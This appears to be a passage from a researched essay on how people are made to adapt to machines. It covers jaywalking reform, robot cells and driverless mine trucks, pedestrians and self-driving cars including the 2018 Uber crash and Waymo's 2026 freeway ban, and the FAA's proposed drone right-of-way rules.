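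The reformers' main argument was about policing. Kansas City officers wrote about 123 jaywalking tickets from 2018 to 2020, and 65% went to Black residents, who make up less than 30% of the population. Sacramento police issued 233 tickets in 2016, about half of them to African Americans, who were 15% of the city. In 2020 police in San Clemente, California, stopped Kurt Reinhold, a Black father of two, for jaywalking and shot him dead in the struggle that followed. Supporters of New York's change also pointed to unequal ticketing of Black and Latino residents, according to GBH's *New York legalized jaywalking. Could Massachusetts be next* (2024). The rule began as a concession to fast cars and lasted about a century. It came under review because of how officers enforced it, not because brakes had improved enormously since 1925.

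The reforms restore only part of what pedestrians lost in the 1920s. In California, pedestrians outside a crosswalk must still yield to cars close enough to be an immediate hazard. New York's law allows people to cross anywhere, but those outside a crosswalk have no right of way, according to a news report reposted on the forum lemm.ee. People may enter the road again without fearing a ticket, but they still bear most of the duty to adapt.

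Opponents predicted more deaths. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier bill in 2021, noting that in 63% of fatal pedestrian crashes the pedestrian had acted against traffic controls or safety laws. But that figure counts people who broke the rules in dispute, and it doesn't show how many of them would have lived if the rules had been different or the cars slower.

As a rough check, each row of the table uses Jackson and colleagues' state totals to compare the last full year before a reform with the preliminary count for 2025.

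| State and date of reform | Pedestrian deaths before | Deaths in 2025 | Change | US change, same years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, March 2021 | 114 (2020) | 139 | +22% | 0% |
| Nevada, June 2021 | 82 (2020) | 112 | +37% | 0% |
| California, January 2023 | 1,208 (2022) | 828 | −31% | −13% |
| Colorado (Denver only), January 2023 | 107 (2022) | 129 | +21% | −13% |
| New York (New York City only), October 2024 | 317 (2023) | 220 | −31% | −10% |

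Deaths fell much faster than the national figure in two of these states and rose in the other three, so the table supports neither side. The timing also doesn't fit a simple effect of the law. Nearly two-thirds of California's fall came in 2025, more than two years after its reform, and most of Nevada's rise came in 2023. Two rows give statewide figures, although only one city in each of those states changed its rules. The Virginia and Nevada comparisons start from 2020, when the pandemic disrupted travel, and the numbers in both states are small enough to vary a lot by chance.

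Schmitt's *The Progress of Jaywalking Reform*, an early count written for an advocacy group that supported the changes, found no noticeable effect in Virginia or Nevada either. *Jaywalking in California* (Santos, Lutzker and Griswold, 2026), a University of California report, uses crash and police data that end in 2022, just before the state's law took effect. It recommends that the state keep tracking crashes and police stops, and also collect data on the streets themselves, because wide roads with few crosswalks encourage people to cross between them.

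## Why are people kept away from robots in factories, mines and driverless railways?

The owner of a factory, mine or railway controls the site and employs most of the people on it, so the owner can change where people may walk without having to persuade a city. Separating people from machines in such places is therefore common and mostly uncontroversial, and accident reports show fairly well where it fails.

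### Robot cells and robot-only floors

Many industrial robot arms move heavy loads at speed and have no sensor to detect a person in the way. In 1979 a robot at a Ford casting plant in Michigan killed Robert Williams, a worker who had climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts by hand. The usual protection is a cell, a fenced area that covers the arm's reach, with a gate that stops the robot when opened. The gate is as important as the fence because someone has to go in when the robot jams or drops something.

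In Amazon's Kiva warehouses, where robots bring the shelves to the workers, the robot cell covers much of the building. In the layout Autor describes, people have no routine reason to walk among the robots, but items still fall off shelves.

Amazon has changed how staff enter areas where robots work. Brad Porter, then a vice-president at Amazon Robotics, describes the older procedure in Built In's *Safety wearable helps robots steer clear of Amazon warehouse workers*. Workers marked out the squares of the floor grid where they would be, and software sent the robots around them. In 2018 Amazon began issuing a vest with built-in sensors that automatically alerts the robots to the wearer. The robots slow down or change route, and they stop if they get too close. More than 25 sites had the vest within about a year, according to TechCrunch. Amazon says 25 to 30 people on a shift wear it at one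 Californian site.

Amazon also said that the vests had alerted robots more than a million times since their introduction the year before, Mogg reported for Digital Trends. The number of alerts doesn't show how many collisions the vests prevented. Wearing a vest is easier than marking squares, but workers still have to make themselves detectable, and the robots' obstacle sensors are the backup for anyone without a vest.

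### Driverless trucks in Western Australia

Driverless haul trucks carry ore and waste rock around open-pit mines. In July 2025 China had 2,090, up from 562 a year earlier, and Australia had 1,024, according to GlobalData figures in Mining Technology. In an older assessment, the mining company Rio Tinto found that each driverless truck worked about 700 hours a year more than a conventional one, at 15% lower cost, according to the trade magazine Skillings.

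The main guidance in Western Australia is the Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), a code of practice that courts may rely on when deciding which precautions were reasonable. It recommends keeping driverless trucks apart from crewed vehicles where possible, controlling entry points, and considering separate roads for light vehicles. Everyone on site should learn about the hazards, and even an emergency team may need an escort into the driverless area.

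People can't be kept out completely because they have to water and grade the roads and recover trucks that break down. Crewed vehicles in the driverless area report their positions to the control system, which projects a "safety bubble" around each one and holds any driverless truck that would enter it. A screen in the cab shows the driver each truck's "permission line", the path the system has cleared it to follow.

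Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues (2024), in *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*, examined 53 incident summaries published by the state regulator between 2010 and 2021. In the most common type, with 18 cases, a crewed vehicle crossed a driverless truck's permission line, and seven of these cases ended in a collision. In ten other incidents, trucks lost their grip on wet roads. The counts show how separation fails, but they can't give an accident rate because they cover only the incidents the regulator chose to summarise.

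WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes a collision between a truck and a water cart in August 2014. A control room operator had directed the truck to turn right and loop round to an excavator as the water cart approached from the other direction. The turn existed in the control system, but nobody had signposted it or marked it on the ground, so the water cart's driver had to respect a boundary that existed only in software. The driver had a screen but did not fully understand where the truck was going. The truck was travelling at about 40 kilometres an hour, and the driver suffered minor injuries in the collision.

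The screens can distract drivers. One driver, concentrating on a screen mounted between the front seats, ended up four metres from a truck that had made an emergency stop. In another incident, a light vehicle drove through a junction less than ten metres from a turning truck and carried on. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues think the driver most likely trusted the truck to stop. If so, the truck's reliability had made the driver more reckless. On a wet road, the truck might not have stopped in time.

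WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* describes a more worrying failure, in which two trucks stopped after a trailer that provided wireless coverage broke down. Two workers went to drive them away by hand, believing that the trucks had lost contact with the control system. The trucks were still connected, but had stopped as a precaution because crewed vehicles nearby had lost contact. When someone deactivated the last of those vehicles, its safety bubble vanished and the system acted as if no one was there. The trucks, which had not detected either worker, sounded their horns and set off as the workers were about to board. One worker got into the cab and took control, and the other jumped clear.

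Mines also restrict access around trucks with human drivers. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 214* describes a loaded haul truck hitting supervisors in a light vehicle after they entered a single-lane controlled area without following the entry procedure. The operation appears to have used ordinary, human-driven trucks. A haul truck is dangerous to a small vehicle whether or not it has a driver. Mines added the position reports, bubbles and permission lines for driverless trucks.

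Estimates of how much safer the mines have become differ widely. Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022), in *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection*, analysed 998 incidents at one Western Australian mine. Crewed trucks had 968 incidents per million hours of driving and driverless trucks had 866, about a tenth fewer. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite the same study as showing that the overall incident rate at BHP's Jimblebar mine fell by more than 90% over the four years in which driverless trucks were introduced. Both figures could be right if incidents fell steeply for both kinds of truck, but then something other than removing the drivers must explain much of the fall.

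Incident rates are also a poor guide to who gets hurt. Two driverless trucks travelling at 27 and 14 kilometres an hour collided at Jimblebar after one slid on a rain-slicked road, according to Mining Technology's *Two autonomous trucks collide in heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar hub*. No workers were present, so nobody was injured. The clearest safety gain from driverless trucks is that nobody is in the cab in a crash like this.

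### Platform doors and track sensors

Passengers on a driverless metro have had no training, but they need no instructions if doors along the platform edge keep them off the track. Lille opened a driverless metro in 1983 with platform doors that open only when a train is standing behind them. Paris fitted platform doors to every station on Line 1, its oldest metro line, before driverless trains replaced conventional ones there in 2011 and 2012.

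Nuremberg and Vancouver run driverless trains past open platforms. Sensors monitor the track beside the platform and stop approaching trains when a person or a large object falls in, so passengers don't have to be walled off from the track. However, a sensor sensitive enough to catch every fall will sometimes stop trains for a dropped bag. Platform doors avoid most of these false alarms, but they are expensive to add to an old line, where platforms may curve and trains must stop exactly in line with the doors.

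Driverless trains are only part of the reason for platform doors. London's Jubilee line extension and the Seoul metro have them at stations served by trains with drivers. A train that enters a station at 50 kilometres an hour and brakes at 1.3 metres per second squared needs 74 metres to stop, so a driver who sees someone fall just ahead can do very little. But a driver sometimes notices a person on the track early enough to stop, and a railway that removes the driver has to replace that protection. The doors restrict passengers very little, since nobody was allowed to walk on the rails before.

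### Robots outside the fence

Other robots have moved out of their cells. In 2025 the International Organization for Standardization published a new edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots. It was the first major revision since 2011 and took nearly eight years, according to the Association for Advancing Automation's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025). The new edition includes rules for robots that work beside people, which used to be in a separate specification, ISO/TS 15066.

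One way to remove the fence is to track the person with scanners or cameras, so that the robot slows and stops before they can meet. The gap between them has to cover how far both the person and the robot travel while the robot reacts and stops. Suppose an arm moving at 1 metre per second takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.4 seconds to stop. If nobody measures the person's speed, the specification assumes a walking pace of 1.6 metres per second. The person covers 0.8 metres, and the arm covers 0.1 metres before braking and 0.2 while braking, so the gap has to be 1.1 metres, before any allowance for sensor error or an outstretched hand. If the arm moves at half that speed and stops in half the time, 0.58 metres is enough. Someone who runs at the robot exceeds the assumed speed, so the gap may be too short, just as the following distance of a self-driving car may be too short if the driver ahead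 brakes harder than expected.

Another way is to limit the force of any contact so that a bump doesn't injure anyone. The changes listed in ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* include new robot classes and a test for the maximum force that robots in the lower class can exert. The 2011 edition required only a few safety functions, and the new one requires more than 20, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. Both methods make the robot slower or weaker, which is why fences remain wherever fast, heavy work is profitable.

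The committee also discourages the word "cobot", short for collaborative robot. ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard* explains that the term "collaborative" describes the application, and that any robot can qualify with the right external equipment. Even a gentle robot arm is dangerous if it is holding a knife, so a firm has to assess the whole task, including what the people beside the robot will do.

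Kiva warehouses are strong evidence that fences did not come down mainly because employers had already made people's work predictable. Few jobs are more tightly scripted than picking from a shelf that a laser points at, yet the robots there stayed on their own floor. IEEE Spectrum's *What's Going on With Amazon's "High-Tech" Warehouse Robots?*, from about 2021, observed that Kiva's machines worked only in highly structured surroundings, while other companies already had mobile robots on ordinary warehouse floors. People in both kinds of warehouse did similar work, so the difference lay mostly in the robots. Predictable work probably played some part, because factory work was highly standardised long before collaborative robots arrived, and the risks of a task with fixed steps are much easier to assess.

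Amazon later followed with Proteus, which it announced in 2022 and now uses at sites such as its warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana. The robot moves carts through areas where staff walk, and it stops when someone steps in front of it. Sensing people isn't always enough, though. A wheeled robot can protect people by cutting its power, but a two-legged robot that does so may fall on them. Agility Robotics' two-legged robot Digit started work in a Georgia warehouse in 2024 in an area closed to people.

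### Why workers and passengers mostly accept this

People can usually see a fence, a gate or a platform door and tell which side of it they are on. This is a great advantage over a citywide rule. The water cart driver in Western Australia did not have that advantage, because the turn existed only on a computer.

Workers who must keep out of a robot's way are paid, and their employer has to train them. The Department of Mines and Petroleum also requires mines to have a system for consulting and retraining the people affected whenever equipment or working methods change. This consultation does not let workers veto automation, which the department calls a commercial decision. The working group that drafted the department's code consisted of mine operators, equipment manufacturers and the department. Workers therefore get some say in how they adapt to automation, but much less in whether they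 have to. They are still better off than the pedestrians of Los Angeles in 1925, who were neither paid nor consulted.

It is also clear that a mine operator can be held responsible, because it has a legal duty of care. After the water cart collision, the regulator could point to the mine's poor procedures for changing roads in the control system. It is less clear how the operator and the companies that build the system share responsibility, since each depends on information from the other, and the department recommends that they agree on their roles in advance.

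Mines must also report certain failures to the regulator, such as a driverless truck malfunctioning and leaving its designated area or not stopping when told to. Outsiders know how separation fails in Western Australian pits largely because mines have to report these failures, whereas most of their information about the vests in Amazon's warehouses comes from Amazon.

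## Are self-driving cars changing the rules for everyone else on the road?

Motoring clubs in the 1920s wanted pedestrians out of the way so that cars could go faster. In 2018, some promoters of self-driving cars asked pedestrians to change their behavior because the software often couldn't tell what they were about to do. Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher whose fund had invested in the self-driving start-up Drive.AI, told the Los Angeles Times that the message to the public was "Please be lawful and please be considerate." The newspaper took this to mean no jaywalking.

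Ng's request had a technical basis. Crosswalks have painted markings and signals, so software is more likely to recognise someone there as a pedestrian. Ng also argued that people had always adapted to new kinds of transport. They learned not to stand on railway tracks and to drive carefully near school buses because a child might run out.

Those two examples support opposite conclusions. People keep off the tracks because a train can't stop for them. Drivers slow down around a school bus because children are unpredictable and cars are dangerous. If self-driving cars are like the cars near a school bus, the example supports making them more cautious rather than making pedestrians more predictable.

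Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, said that Ng was moving the goalposts, and that if cars were safe only when fully separated from people, we already had that technology in trains. The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that the industry had promised to end traffic deaths but now seemed to require everyone else to change their behaviour first. Uber and Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, told the newspaper that they aimed to build cars that could handle the world as it is.

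### The crash in Tempe

Five months earlier, one of Uber's test cars had killed a pedestrian. On the evening of March 18, 2018, the car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 miles an hour along a lit road in Tempe, Arizona, when a 49-year-old woman began pushing her bicycle across it where there was no crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such accidents, reconstructed the next few seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

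The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then switched several times between the two before settling on a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software ignored its record of where she had been. It therefore predicted that she was either standing still or travelling along the next lane, and neither prediction had her crossing the car's path.

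Uber's engineers had programmed the software to assume that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. It made no such assumption about a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, although it could infer that someone was crossing if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian for long enough. It never classified this woman as one. The investigators wrote that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Uber had in effect built in the assumption that people would follow a jaywalking rule like the one Los Angeles adopted in 1925.

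The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 22 metres from the woman. The car needed about 27 metres to stop at the hardest braking Uber allowed. The software also held off braking for a further second, because Uber was worried about false alarms and relied on the human operator to step in, but it did not alert the operator during that second. The car hit her at 39 miles an hour.

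When the software first classified her as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before the impact, the car was about 48 metres away. Under Uber's own limits on how hard and how suddenly the car could brake, it could have stopped in about 42 metres.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, since she had been looking at her phone and an attentive operator would probably have had time to react. It listed Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight and the pedestrian's decision to cross there as contributing factors. Drugs may have affected the pedestrian's judgement, and she was breaking state law. She would probably have lived if she had followed Ng's advice.

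But fixing the failure did not require pedestrians to change. The sensors had tracked her for more than five seconds, and the software discarded the information. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed, and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when it was too late to avoid a collision. Uber could make these changes to its own cars, whereas Ng's advice relied on every pedestrian following it every time.

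### Crosswalk chicken

A car that reliably stops for people creates a different problem. Adam Millard-Ball, then an environmental studies professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz, described it in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016). In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Millard-Ball saw a similar game wherever a pedestrian and a car both need the same piece of road.

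The table gives illustrative losses, in seconds, for one such meeting. In a collision, the pedestrian loses 10 million seconds, or about four months, and the driver loses a tenth of that.

| | Car yields | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out | Pedestrian 0, car 8 | Pedestrian 10,000,000, car 1,000,000 |
| Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian 10, car 8 | Pedestrian 10, car 0 |

The game between a pedestrian and a driver has two stable outcomes, known as Nash equilibria, in which neither side could do better by changing its choice alone. Either the pedestrian steps out and the driver yields, or the driver keeps going and the pedestrian waits. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* explains that local custom helps determine which happens, and gives the example of Romans who walk calmly through traffic that frightens tourists.

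On most streets the car goes first, even where the pedestrian has the right of way. Hardly any drivers want to hit anyone, but some are drunk or looking at their phones. In the table, stepping out saves the pedestrian 10 seconds and being hit counts as a loss of 10 million seconds, so stepping out is worth it only if the chance that the driver fails to stop is below one in a million. Few pedestrians could be that sure a stranger will stop, so the carelessness of some drivers gives all drivers an advantage.

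If a car always yields, pedestrians can safely step out in front of it and save the 10 seconds they would have spent waiting, so anyone in a hurry steps out. Each encounter delays the car by only 8 seconds, but a car takes just two minutes to cover a kilometre at 30 kilometres an hour, and 15 such encounters would double that.

Millard-Ball thought that city centres might become places where people walk freely and cars crawl. He saw two main ways for planners to respond. They could remove crosswalks, put up fences and step up enforcement against jaywalkers, or they could create pedestrian streets and have cars drop people off at the edge. Scientific American describes a third possibility from his article, that people keep driving themselves because human drivers still have the advantage at the crosswalk.

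The argument assumes, among other things, that the car has room to stop. At 30 miles an hour it needs about 13 metres even if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared the instant somebody appears, so stepping out five metres in front of it is dangerous however well it is programmed. Paul Newman, co-founder of the self-driving software firm Oxbotica, complained to the Los Angeles Times that "sometimes people seem to think Newton's laws no longer apply".

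Pedestrians also need to know which cars will yield. The Drive's *pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* points out that people may be cautious around every car as long as they can't tell which ones have human drivers. A robotaxi with a spinning sensor on its roof is easy to identify, but the car in the next lane may have a distracted human at the wheel.

Finally, people may not weigh up crossings as the model assumes. Kalantari, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Driver-Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings*, found that what drivers and pedestrians do there does not match the Nash equilibrium. The simplest part of the model is enough to conclude that people will take advantage of a car that always stops, but estimating how often they will do it requires much more.

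### Giving the car a threat

Some engineers want to change this game of chicken between pedestrians and cars by making the car yield less readily. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested this on a small self-driving vehicle that carries one passenger. They divided the approach to the crossing point into squares. On every turn, the pedestrian and the vehicle each go fast or slow, and they collide if neither slows down in time. In the mathematical solution, both become more likely to yield as they get closer, but neither is ever certain to. The small chance that the vehicle won't yield gives the pedestrian a reason to let it pass.

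Twenty-seven volunteers each crossed in front of the vehicle 20 times. Pedestrians went first in 57% of the conflicts and the vehicle in 43%, so a vehicle that sometimes held its course got a reasonable share of the crossings. The volunteers also became more likely to yield as the vehicle came closer, much as the model predicted.

The experiment's safety rules make it a weak guide to real streets. The vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, the volunteers had to take tiny steps to match its speed, and a passenger could cut the power at any moment. The model fitted the volunteers' behaviour best if they treated a collision as no worse than losing three seconds, when people in real traffic would presumably put the figure in the millions. The passenger made three emergency stops, and each time the volunteer admitted to deliberately testing whether the passenger would stop. They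 said they would have been less aggressive without that protection. This is a small but direct demonstration of Millard-Ball's point, since the people who pushed hardest did so because they knew somebody would stop for them.

A car that might not stop shifts some of the duty to adapt back to pedestrians without any change in the law. Soni and Fox suggest that the threat need not be a collision, because coming uncomfortably close could be enough to make people give way. That is much better than hitting them, but it still means designing a machine to make people uneasy so that they will change their behavior. The public would also find this hard to notice, because the decision would be a few numbers in the car's software.

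### What people do around robotaxis

Millard-Ball's forecast of streets full of strolling pedestrians assumed a city where most cars drive themselves, and no such city exists yet. The evidence from real streets so far is mostly anecdotal. The Los Angeles Times reported that by 2018 people were regularly pranking Waymo's cars by stepping in front of them, moving away and stepping back again. The transport writer Andrew Miller argues in Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem* that pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers in Phoenix are starting to learn that a robotaxi will not insist on its right of way. But his main example, a man who strolls across against the signal, is hypothetical.

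Robotaxis have nonetheless kept running and grown in number. Waymo gave more than a million rides a month in the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles County in late 2025, according to CBS News, and in November 2026 Fortune reported a total of more than half a million a week across all its cities. If pedestrians were routinely blocking the cars, passengers would presumably have gone elsewhere. This is only weak evidence against the gloomier forecasts, because robotaxis are still a small part of traffic and a pedestrian who trusts one still has to think about the cars around it. The incentive to step out in front of one will grow as the share of driverless cars rises.

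### How cities might respond

Miller considers four responses, which he calls acceptance, authority, separation and culture.

Acceptance means letting people take advantage of the cars. Miller expects that cyclists would then stop checking before they merge, delivery drivers would double-park in front of robotaxis, and buses and ambulances would get stuck in the resulting traffic. Millard-Ball was more hopeful, since slow cars could make a city centre a better place to walk. American cities are now closest to acceptance, though mostly by default, since those that loosened their jaywalking laws did not do so because of robotaxis.

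Authority means using the cars' cameras to identify and automatically fine people who obstruct them. Miller finds the idea tempting but expects no Western city to try it, because it requires surveillance and because robotaxi companies know that a public backlash could get them banned. California has moved in the opposite direction. Its new rules let police cite the company when one of its driverless cars breaks a traffic law, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Emergency officials can also draw a boundary on a digital map and order driverless cars to leave or avoid the area within two minutes, so an ambulance crew can clear robotaxis from an emergency without asking bystanders to do anything. The California DMV warns in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* that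 companies whose cars ignore such an order may face restrictions or lose their permits.

Separation would reserve some main roads for driverless cars, with pedestrians crossing only at set points. In exchange, other streets would become slow zones that everyone shares. Miller thinks this could work in a newly built town but would take decades in an existing city, because it needs kerbs, fences and a lot of public agreement.

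San Francisco's Market Street shows how self-driving cars might get an exclusive lane with less construction. In 2020 the city closed the eastern part of the street to private cars, mainly to help buses, cyclists and pedestrians. That ban wasn't made for self-driving cars, so it isn't the kind of restriction at issue here. But in 2025 Mayor Daniel Lurie let Waymo's cars back in, along with some chauffeured ride-hailing cars. This gave robotaxis access to a street that most motorists still can't use, without any new restriction.

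Miller himself prefers to change the culture so that obstructing a robotaxi becomes shameful, the way smoking in restaurants became unacceptable. He suggests loud alarms, or a remote operator who tells the offender over a loudspeaker to step away from the car. He wants people to think of the passenger, who might be a nurse on the way to a shift.

The history of jaywalking is a closer and less comfortable comparison. The motoring clubs of the 1920s relied on ridicule too. Shaming somebody who repeatedly jumps in front of a car for fun seems fair, but shaming somebody who crosses in the middle of the block because the car will stop is different, because the city has to decide whether people should be able to do that. A robotaxi company with a loudspeaker on every car would have a lot of influence over that decision.

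Tennant, Neels and colleagues (2021) report in *Code, Culture, and Concrete* that some enthusiasts for self-driving cars want pedestrians to carry radio tags that the cars' sensors can pick up. The researchers object that a car might miss somebody without a tag. A car that treats tags as extra information would be safer for people who carry them and no worse for others. The danger comes when engineers start to rely on the tags. In Western Australia, mine trucks set off towards two workers because the control system took the loss of a signal to mean that nobody was there.

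A mine can make sure that every vehicle in the pit has a transmitter, but a city can't make sure that every child and visitor carries one, or that its battery is charged. Tennant and colleagues worry that cities would then shut people without a working transmitter out of some streets on the grounds that they are vulnerable, just as pedestrians are kept off motorways now. Carrying a transmitter, at first a voluntary safety measure, could become a condition for using the road.

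### A highway code for machines

Engineers have to program the rules of the road into self-driving cars, but much of what drivers do isn't in any rulebook. An engineer at a self-driving company told Tennant and colleagues that courts often seem to work out who was responsible only after a crash, which doesn't help someone programming a car in advance. Another pointed out that the driver's handbook doesn't cover what to do when someone crosses the street on a skateboard.

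In 2019 McDermid and colleagues, writing with a company that was developing self-driving cars, proposed a digital highway code. It would be a complete, public set of traffic laws and driving conventions that machines can read. It would cover situations in which human drivers improvise, specifying when a car may cross the centre line to get round an obstruction, whether it may mount the pavement, and how it should treat a broken traffic light.

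A public code would let everyone see what the cars are supposed to do, instead of leaving each company to decide privately. It might also protect people outside the cars. Tennant and colleagues accept that a digital code could make it possible to enforce an exact minimum distance for passing or following, which police can rarely do now.

They object that turning the rules into code would remove the distinctions between them, make them rigid and make them the same everywhere. Road users in Britain follow laws that they must obey, official advice that they should follow, and unwritten customs. In a survey of 8,971 people in 15 countries, 88% agreed that the road has unwritten rules. A single code would tend to treat laws, advice and customs alike. The Highway Code advises drivers making way for an ambulance to avoid mounting the kerb, but drivers sometimes do it anyway, and usually nobody minds.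 Code would have to specify in advance whether this is allowed. Customs also vary from place to place. In Pittsburgh, for instance, drivers traditionally let the first car turning left go ahead of oncoming traffic when the light changes.

Part of this objection is weaker than it looks, because software doesn't have to treat every rule as absolute. Planning programs commonly assign a penalty to each undesirable move and choose the option with the lowest total, so a car could avoid mounting the kerb unless an ambulance needs the space. The rules could also differ between cities, and rules that applied only to self-driving cars would leave human drivers and pedestrians as free to improvise as before.

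The objection is stronger when it concerns later rule changes. Suppose a self-driving car has to leave 1.5 metres when it overtakes a cyclist, as the Highway Code advises at speeds up to 30 miles an hour. If the bicycle's outer edge is a metre from the verge and the car is two metres wide, the car needs 4.5 metres to pass. On a four-metre lane, it must stay behind. A human driver might slow to walking pace and squeeze by while the cyclist pulls in. With a queue of driverless cars behind every cyclist, somebody would soon propose a rule that cyclists must stop and let them pass. The car's fixed rule would have created demand for restricting cyclists, even if nobody had set out to do so.

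Some people in the industry hope that self-driving cars will change the rules for everyone else. The engineer who complained about the courts thought that his company's rules would educate other road users, and asked, "why wouldn't we change the law to follow these rules?" Degan, writing in 2019 for Mobileye's owner, Intel, hoped that Mobileye's formulas for safe driving might become "a formal, enforceable and binding contract". If that happened, a human driver who departed from the formulas could be at fault for a crash, even if other drivers would have considered the manoeuvre normal.

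Tennant and colleagues accept that some adjustments to the rules might be worth making for safety or access, but they want a public debate about them. In 2021 the discussion was mostly in the technical language of standards, which few pedestrians or cyclists would ever come across.

### The position in late 2026

The safety argument for making pedestrians more predictable is much weaker than it was when Ng made it. Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. The company calculates that they were involved in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). That implies about 185 injury crashes instead of about 1,025. *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (Carscoops, 2026) reports a 95%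 reduction in serious crashes.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, also found that Waymo's cars crashed 68% less often than human drivers. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, cautions that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. The size of the gap is therefore less certain than the finding that Waymo's cars crashed less often.

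Loupia (2026) reports in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* that Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers is even greater for pedestrians and cyclists. Its cars achieved this on ordinary streets where people jaywalk, which is legal in several places. A city that wanted to restrict pedestrians for the sake of robotaxis would now find it hard to argue that the cars can't cope with them, and would have to argue instead that pedestrians slow the cars down.

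Waymo's worst recent trouble came on freeways, where pedestrians are not allowed. On November 5, 2026, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from all state freeways from November 11, citing an "imminent hazard" to public safety (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Similar incidents had occurred in May, and *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that they continued despite earlier corrective measures.

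Waymo replied that the construction zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. It also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, although the order covered only California. According to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, it had offered them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. This was the second time that year the company had halted freeway rides in California over safety, according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Its cars kept running as usual on other streets.

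A freeway is about as simple as a public road gets, with no crossings, no oncoming traffic and nobody on foot. It is an envelope in Floridi's sense, and human drivers were using it long before Waymo. The cars got into trouble when construction crews and police officers changed the road at short notice, as they are entitled to do. In 2014 Google's car needed its human operator when a police officer was directing traffic, and in 2026 a much more capable car still misjudged a similar situation.

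California's DMV put the whole duty to adapt on Waymo, and the ban will stay until the company shows that it has fixed the problem. The state could instead have tried to make its road crews easier for the cars to understand, for example by requiring them to broadcast the position of every cone and closure. That would have put part of the duty on the workers, and the cars would still have been dangerous whenever a crew forgot.

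The ban is a clear case of a regulator restricting the machine rather than the people, but it doesn't show that regulators will generally do so. The DMV issues Waymo's permits and doesn't supervise road crews, so restricting the cars was the obvious step. The ban also caused passengers fairly little inconvenience, since they could take another route or a car with a human driver. The choice would be harder if a large share of Californians commuted by robotaxi and the ban stranded them, because robotaxis would then have as many defenders as cars had in Los Angeles in the 1920s.

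## Must pilots make themselves visible to drones?

California made Waymo adapt to road crews and police officers, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has proposed that pilots do more of the adapting to drones. Under its August 2025 proposal, known as Part 108, a delivery or inspection drone flying beyond its operator's sight would usually have the right of way over a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position. Pilots who wanted drones to keep clear of them would need a transmitter.

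### See and avoid

Outside the busiest airspace, pilots flying in good weather prevent collisions mainly by looking out of the window. They must "see and avoid" other aircraft, whatever equipment those aircraft carry. When two aircraft of different types converge, American rules generally give priority to the less manoeuvrable one. A balloon has priority over a glider, for example, and a glider over an aeroplane.

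Under the current rules for small drones, called Part 107, a drone must yield to every other aircraft, and its operator must keep it in sight and watch the air around it. To fly it out of sight, the operator needs a waiver from the FAA and must explain how the drone will detect and avoid other aircraft. The FAA had approved more than 1,000 of these waivers by December 2025, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Transforming Aviation* (2026).

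Drones are well suited to yielding because many can stop in mid-air or change course abruptly, but they first have to detect the other aircraft, which is difficult. Detection is easiest when the other aircraft transmits its position. A system called ADS-B Out transmits an aircraft's satellite-derived position, altitude and speed at least once a second, and a drone operator told GAO that its drones can pick up the signal from a few miles away. Pilots call an aircraft that transmits this information electronically conspicuous. The FAA requires ADS-B Out around major airports and at high altitudes, but not in most of the airspace near the ground.

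Finding an aircraft that isn't transmitting its position is much harder. Cameras have trouble telling aircraft from birds, and clouds can block their view. Microphones can detect a propeller, but they also pick up wind and road traffic, and a glider may have no propeller at all. Ground radar works at night but can have a short range and is hard to move, so it suits a fixed site better than a delivery route. Extra sensors also make a drone heavier and therefore more dangerous if it hits something.

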